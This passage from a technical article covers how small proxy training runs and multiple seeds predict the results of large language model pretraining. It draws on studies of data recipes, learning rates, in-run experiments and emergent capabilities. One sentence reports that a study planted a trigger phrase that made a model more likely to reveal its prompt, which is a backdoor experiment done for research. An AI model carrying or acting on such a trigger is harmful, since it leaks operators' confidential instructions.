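A developer with enough compute for a few pretraining runs can vary both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The next table divides ten candidates in four ways, using Yang and Park's standard deviations, the normal approximation and the earlier compute values of P = 100, F = 2 and E = 1.

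| Pretraining runs | Fine-tuning runs of each | Expected best above the mean | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.032 | 130 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.046 | 230 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.058 | 530 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.064 | 1,030 |

The second pretraining run adds the most for the compute it takes. Going from five runs to ten nearly doubles the compute for a gain of 0.006. If r were 0.16, as on HANS, even the second run would add little. With published pretrained models, P is zero and all four rows take 30 units, so the developer should start every candidate from a different pretraining seed.

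## What many small training runs predict about a large one

A developer who can afford only one or two large pretraining runs may be able to afford hundreds of small ones. Researchers call a small run that stands in for a larger one a proxy run. By Denain and Wu's formula, with the same utilisation and rent as before, training a model with 150 million weights on 15 billion tokens costs about $30, so 200 such runs cost about $6,000.

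The score of a run depends on its recipe r, its size s and its seed z:

score(r, s, z) = m(r, s) + d(r, s, z)

Here m is the recipe's average score at that size, and d is how far one seed lands from the average. A developer might hope to learn three things about the large size from small runs:

- the average m, to choose between recipes;
- the spread of d, to decide how many candidates to train;
- the value of d for one particular large run, to know in advance whether it will turn out well.

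Small training runs often predict a recipe's average results at larger sizes well enough to rank recipes. They can also indicate how much results will vary between large runs of the same recipe if that variation changes smoothly with size, which it doesn't always do. There is no good evidence that they can predict how one particular large run will turn out.

### Ranking 25 data recipes

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models predict which training data will suit a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. The recipes included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with some sources removed or low-quality pages filtered out. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion tokens at the largest size.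 The work took about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

Developers normally train only the winning recipe at full size, so they never find out whether a rejected recipe would have done better. Magnusson and colleagues could check because they trained all 25 recipes at the largest size. In each of the 300 pairs of recipes, the true winner is the one whose three largest models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' results predict the same winner. Guessing would give 50%.

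Models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the winner in about 80 per cent of pairs. Each took about 2 per cent of the compute of a model with a billion weights, because it had fewer weights and was trained on fewer tokens.

Some of the remaining errors may come from variation in the large models' scores. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds at the largest size was as high as 2 points on most tests. If two recipes differ by 1 point on average and their runs vary that much, the better recipe has the higher three-run average only about 73 per cent of the time, so no proxy can consistently match the measured ranking.

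The tests also differed in how easy they were to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 100,000 times less compute were enough to rank the recipes consistently. HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible ending, needed far larger proxy models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the largest models gave a better ranking than a trivial one.

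Magnusson and colleagues trace these differences partly to the variation between seeds and the variation between recipes. Small models rank recipes well when results vary little between seeds and a lot between recipes. Stress-test scores often vary strongly with the seed, so a developer who compares recipes on a stress test would need to average several small runs of each.

The scoring method matters too. Small models fail nearly every question on code-writing tests, so accuracy can't distinguish the recipes. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy on two code tests rose from a trivial level to about 80 per cent. This didn't help on two mathematics tests, and it helped less as the small models approached the target size, where accuracy tended to predict better.

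### Recipes that overtake one another

A ranking at one small size is wrong whenever one recipe overtakes another as models grow. In principle, a developer can catch this by training several sizes and fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the training compute C. Magnusson and colleagues used

L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

where A, α and E are numbers fitted separately for each recipe, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A second fitted curve turns the loss into accuracy.

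Suppose two recipes both have α = 0.5. The first has A = 2 and E = 2.0, and the second has A = 1.5 and E = 2.2. The second has the lower loss at one unit of compute (3.7 versus 4.0), but the first has the lower loss at 100 units (2.2 versus 2.35).

In the experiment, none of eight ways of fitting such curves beat ranking the recipes at one small size with the same compute. The fitted trends often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Ranking at one size worked well, which implies that real crossings were fairly rare among these recipes between these sizes.

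### Models of 57 million and 760 million weights

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) compared 760-million-weight models to much smaller ones trained on the same data. Of the ten training sets, six came from single sources such as Wikipedia or books, and four came from data-selection algorithms, one of which deliberately picked the most harmful examples. The researchers measured how closely the small and large models' losses rose and fell together across the sets.

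The main comparison used proxies with 57 million weights, which took 175 times less compute than the large models. The paper's appendix gives 80 million weights and 85 times less compute for the same comparison, so the exact gap is uncertain. The correlation was consistently high on four of six tests: ordinary text from two large collections, HellaSwag, and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). It was weaker on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and TriviaQA (factual questions). The smallest proxies, with 40 million weights and 370 times less compute, did worst on those two.

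High correlations over ten training sets are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. The ten sets were also very different from one another, which makes them easier to rank than two versions of the same web collection that a developer is choosing between.

Small models did not have to do well on a test to be informative about it. Even when they did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, their losses tracked those of the large models. This fits Magnusson and colleagues' results with probabilities on the code tests.

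Predicting loss on individual images was much harder. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to predict how a larger classifier's loss on each image would change if it trained on a different part of the data. Averaged over images, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.19 when the predictions came from the worst small classifiers and 0.21 when they came from the large classifier itself. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to the prediction method and partly to the randomness of retraining, which no small classifier can remove.

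### How the learning rate changes the ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that small-run comparisons of data recipes train every recipe with the same settings, while in practice a company tunes the learning rate and other settings for the data it has chosen. They argue that the best recipe is the one that does best after its own tuning, and that a ranking under fixed settings may not put that recipe first.

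At one common learning rate, a model with 125 million weights had better loss and benchmark scores when trained on a web collection called DCLM than on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. At a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version gave better results on both.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the loss on the validation data by approximately

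−η·a + ½·η²·b

The number a measures how well the direction of the step suits the validation data, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Each recipe has its own a and b. Suppose one recipe has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (by 0.0098 against 0.0089), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.2 (by 0.14 against 0.12). The two recipes lower the loss equally at η = 0.1, and the second is better at any larger η.

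When η is very small, the η² term almost disappears and the ranking depends only on a. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, with large models of up to a billion weights. For each recipe, they tuned the large model's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that limits the size of the weights) over a grid of values.

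| Proxy's learning rate | Rank correlation with the tuned large models | Share of pairs ranked correctly (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³) | below 0.75 | below 78% |
| Very low | above 0.92 | above 88% |

The last column converts the correlations, assuming that scores are normally distributed. By that measure, the proxies with ordinary learning rates did about as well as Magnusson and colleagues' 150-million-weight models. But on many individual tests, their rank correlation was near zero or negative.

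Wang and colleagues also prove that a low learning rate preserves the ranking for sufficiently wide random feature models, which are simplified networks where only the last layer is trained. Real networks have no such guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental.

Wang and colleagues found that proxies trained with very low learning rates differ much less from seed to seed, because their weights move less. A single run is then more reliable for ranking data recipes, but the low learning rate removes the variation a developer would need to measure to plan a candidate pool. Such a proxy has also learned very little, so its score on a stress test would be a poor predictor of a fully trained model's score. A developer therefore needs some proxies with a low learning rate to rank recipes and others with ordinary training to measure the spread.

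### What proxy runs cannot test

König and colleagues treat the choice of a recipe as a question about cause and effect. If ψ is a training recipe, a is a change to it and y is the outcome, such as a test score, the effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ means leaving the recipe alone and E is the average over whatever randomness remains. Measuring this directly for a large model means training it several times with the change and several times without. A proxy experiment measures the same quantity for ψ′, a scaled-down version of the recipe.

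König and colleagues separate the ways in which such an experiment can mislead. More small runs can make the estimate more precise, and because the developer decides which runs get the change, a difference between the two groups is due to the change. But if the effect at ψ′ differs from the effect at ψ, even a thousand small runs would only give a very precise estimate of the wrong effect. They conclude that proxy runs alone can't show whether a result holds at a larger scale or under a different recipe, and that this takes experiments at the larger scale.

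Developers of one open model with 67 billion weights accurately predicted its performance from runs that used 1,000 times less compute. But several groups report that such predictions hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same. Behaviour that appears only above a certain model size can't be studied in smaller models.

A partial check is to predict the results at an intermediate size from the smaller runs, then train a model of that size. If the prediction is wrong, the method probably shouldn't be trusted at larger sizes, but even if it is right, we are still assuming that the method works at full size. The largest models in the studies by Magnusson and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues had about a billion weights, so neither study tests predictions for models with tens or hundreds of billions.

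### Ten experiments in one run

A developer can avoid extrapolating from small runs by running experiments inside the large run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into one pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. They used the design of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and repeated the run at three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights. Nine experiments replaced small parts of the training text, and the tenth added noise to the model's numerical representation of some tokens. The ten experiments together affected 1.8 per cent of the tokens.

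Each experiment has its own test. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed questions and answers from standard benchmarks into the training text, repeating some more often than others, and measured how much this inflated the model's accuracy on those questions. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions repeated four times and by 19 points on those repeated 144 times. In another, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model more likely to reveal its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five broadly matched the earlier results.

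The method works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this before the main run by training existing checkpoints further with the planned changes, and found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. Benchmark questions are a known exception, because training on one benchmark can change scores on another. König and colleagues consider such interference the method's main weakness, since all the experiments change the same weights.

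The method therefore suits narrow changes with narrow effects, such as adding a set of facts and asking about those facts. It fails for several other kinds of experiment:

- Changes to the whole run, such as a different architecture, learning rate or seed, because one run can have only one of each.
- Changes to most of the training data, which leave no room for the other experiments.
- Changes with broad effects, such as text that makes the model more or less likely to refuse requests in general. With ten changes in one model, there is no way to tell which one caused the shift.

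Comparing the finished model's overall score with an ordinary model's doesn't solve the last problem, because differences between seeds can hide a modest effect. Magnusson and colleagues found seed differences of up to 2 points at a similar size. The method has a more basic limit for a developer who wants several candidates, because it produces only one model and so can't be used to measure the spread between seeds.

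### Runs that either succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained far more seeds than usual to measure that spread at several sizes. They wanted to explain emergent capabilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Small networks trained from scratch | 250 | Sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 |
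| Addition | Small networks trained from scratch | 200 | Numbers of length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights | 80, or 20 in some settings | New questions in the same format |
| Turning statements into questions | Small networks trained from scratch | 80 | Sentences where a simple word-order shortcut fails |

Zhao and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The runs shared most of their starting weights, so their spread may differ from that of fully independent pretraining runs.

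On each task, many settings produced two groups of models, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, which suggests it was not an artefact of that scoring. But the ordinary training loss of 80 Qwen models formed a single smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at that loss would not see the two groups.

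In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20 per cent. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both mostly rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably see that jump and conclude that models must reach a certain size to learn addition, although some smaller models had learned it.

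There was also a real threshold in depth. Networks with two layers never learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. No number of seeds would have made a two-layer network succeed, and a developer with only those runs would have wrongly estimated that larger models had no chance of success.

### Better averages without better successes

The average score can improve even when successful runs do not. Suppose that a failed run scores 5 per cent and a successful run scores 90 per cent at every size, and only the chance of success changes.

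| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Standard deviation | Most common score | Runs for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 25.5 | 5% | 29 |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 39.0 | 5% | 9 |
| 4 | 60% | 56.0% | 41.6 | 90% | 4 |
| 8 | 90% | 81.5% | 25.5 | 90% | 2 |

The average rises sixfold, although the best model at the smallest size is as good as the best at the largest. No run scores 56 per cent, so the average is a poor forecast of any single run. The standard deviation can also mislead, because it is the same at the smallest and largest sizes even though the developer needs 29 runs at the smallest and two at the largest. The share of runs that succeed is the number that matters for planning.

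The average can also fall while successful runs improve. In the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as networks became wider, but successful runs improved steadily. For example, if failed runs score zero, and the share of runs that succeed drops from 60 to 40 per cent while their average score rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the overall average falls from 48 to 36 per cent.

### Planning the number of candidates

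A developer can estimate the pass rate of small runs at several sizes and extrapolate to a large one. Suppose 200 runs at each of three sizes, each double the last, give pass rates of 10, 20 and 35 per cent on a stress test. The odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) then slightly more than double with each step. If that continues for two more doublings in size, the pass rate reaches about 72 per cent, and three large runs give a chance of at least 95 per cent that one or more will pass. If the pass rate stays at 35 per cent instead, the developer needs seven. The developer can't tell from the small runs which will happen, but can plan for between three and seven large runs, provided the pass rate doesn't fall.

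Real developers would have to extrapolate much further, since 70 billion weights is nearly nine doublings above 150 million. The spread of results can also change shape as models grow. With a training mixture that was 10 per cent MMLU, the smaller Qwen models split into two groups, while all the larger ones scored at about chance or above. In the question-forming task, the larger networks split instead. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, while most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. A developer with only the three-layer results would have expected every larger model to be mediocre, and would not have planned for a complete failure.

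Small runs can also show which recipe has the higher pass rate, and knowing this may save more compute than any estimate of the spread. If one recipe passes 5 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, a developer needs 59 runs of the first but 14 of the second for a 95 per cent chance of at least one pass. That difference is easy to detect with 100 small runs of each recipe.

Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the training recipe can change a run's odds of success. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the training mixture, most of the smaller Qwen models scored near zero. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above the level of guessing. A developer should therefore look for a better recipe before training more seeds. A better recipe does not always make every run succeed, though, because some runs on the question-forming task learned the wrong rule even with the most favourable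 mixture.

### Whether a lucky seed carries over

If a seed that did well in a small model also did well in a large one, a developer could try hundreds of seeds in small models with little compute and use the best one for the large run.

The starting weights give no reason to expect this. Zhao and colleagues note that one seed's starting weights have no meaningful relation between models of different sizes. A seed only fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses to fill tables of weights. The 513th number, for example, begins the second row of a table with 512 columns but falls in the middle of the first row of a table with 1,024, so it sets a different weight in each.

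A good small run's data order probably wouldn't give a larger model an advantage, even though both could in principle train on the data in the same order. When Yang and Park paired a good run's data order with different starting weights, it lost its advantage even at the same model size, and a larger model always has different starting weights.

Zhao and colleagues plot two seeds across model sizes on the counting task. One improved in a sudden jump and the other almost in a straight line. But they picked these two as the extremes among 250 seeds, so the plot is not evidence that some seeds are consistently better than others.

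They trained the same seeds at every size, so a researcher could test directly whether small runs predict larger ones by correlating the seeds' scores at one size with their scores at the next. With 250 seeds and no real relation, the correlation should fall between about −0.12 and +0.12. Even a weak relation would be useful, because small runs use so little compute. If the correlation between sizes were 0.1, the best of 100 small seeds would be expected to score about 0.25 standard deviations above average in the large model.

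What a good small model has learned might be easier to transfer to a larger model than its seed, for example by Yang and Park's distillation. But a larger model has longer activation vectors, so the method would need an extra step to match them to the small model's, and their experiments don't show whether the advantage would remain after that step.
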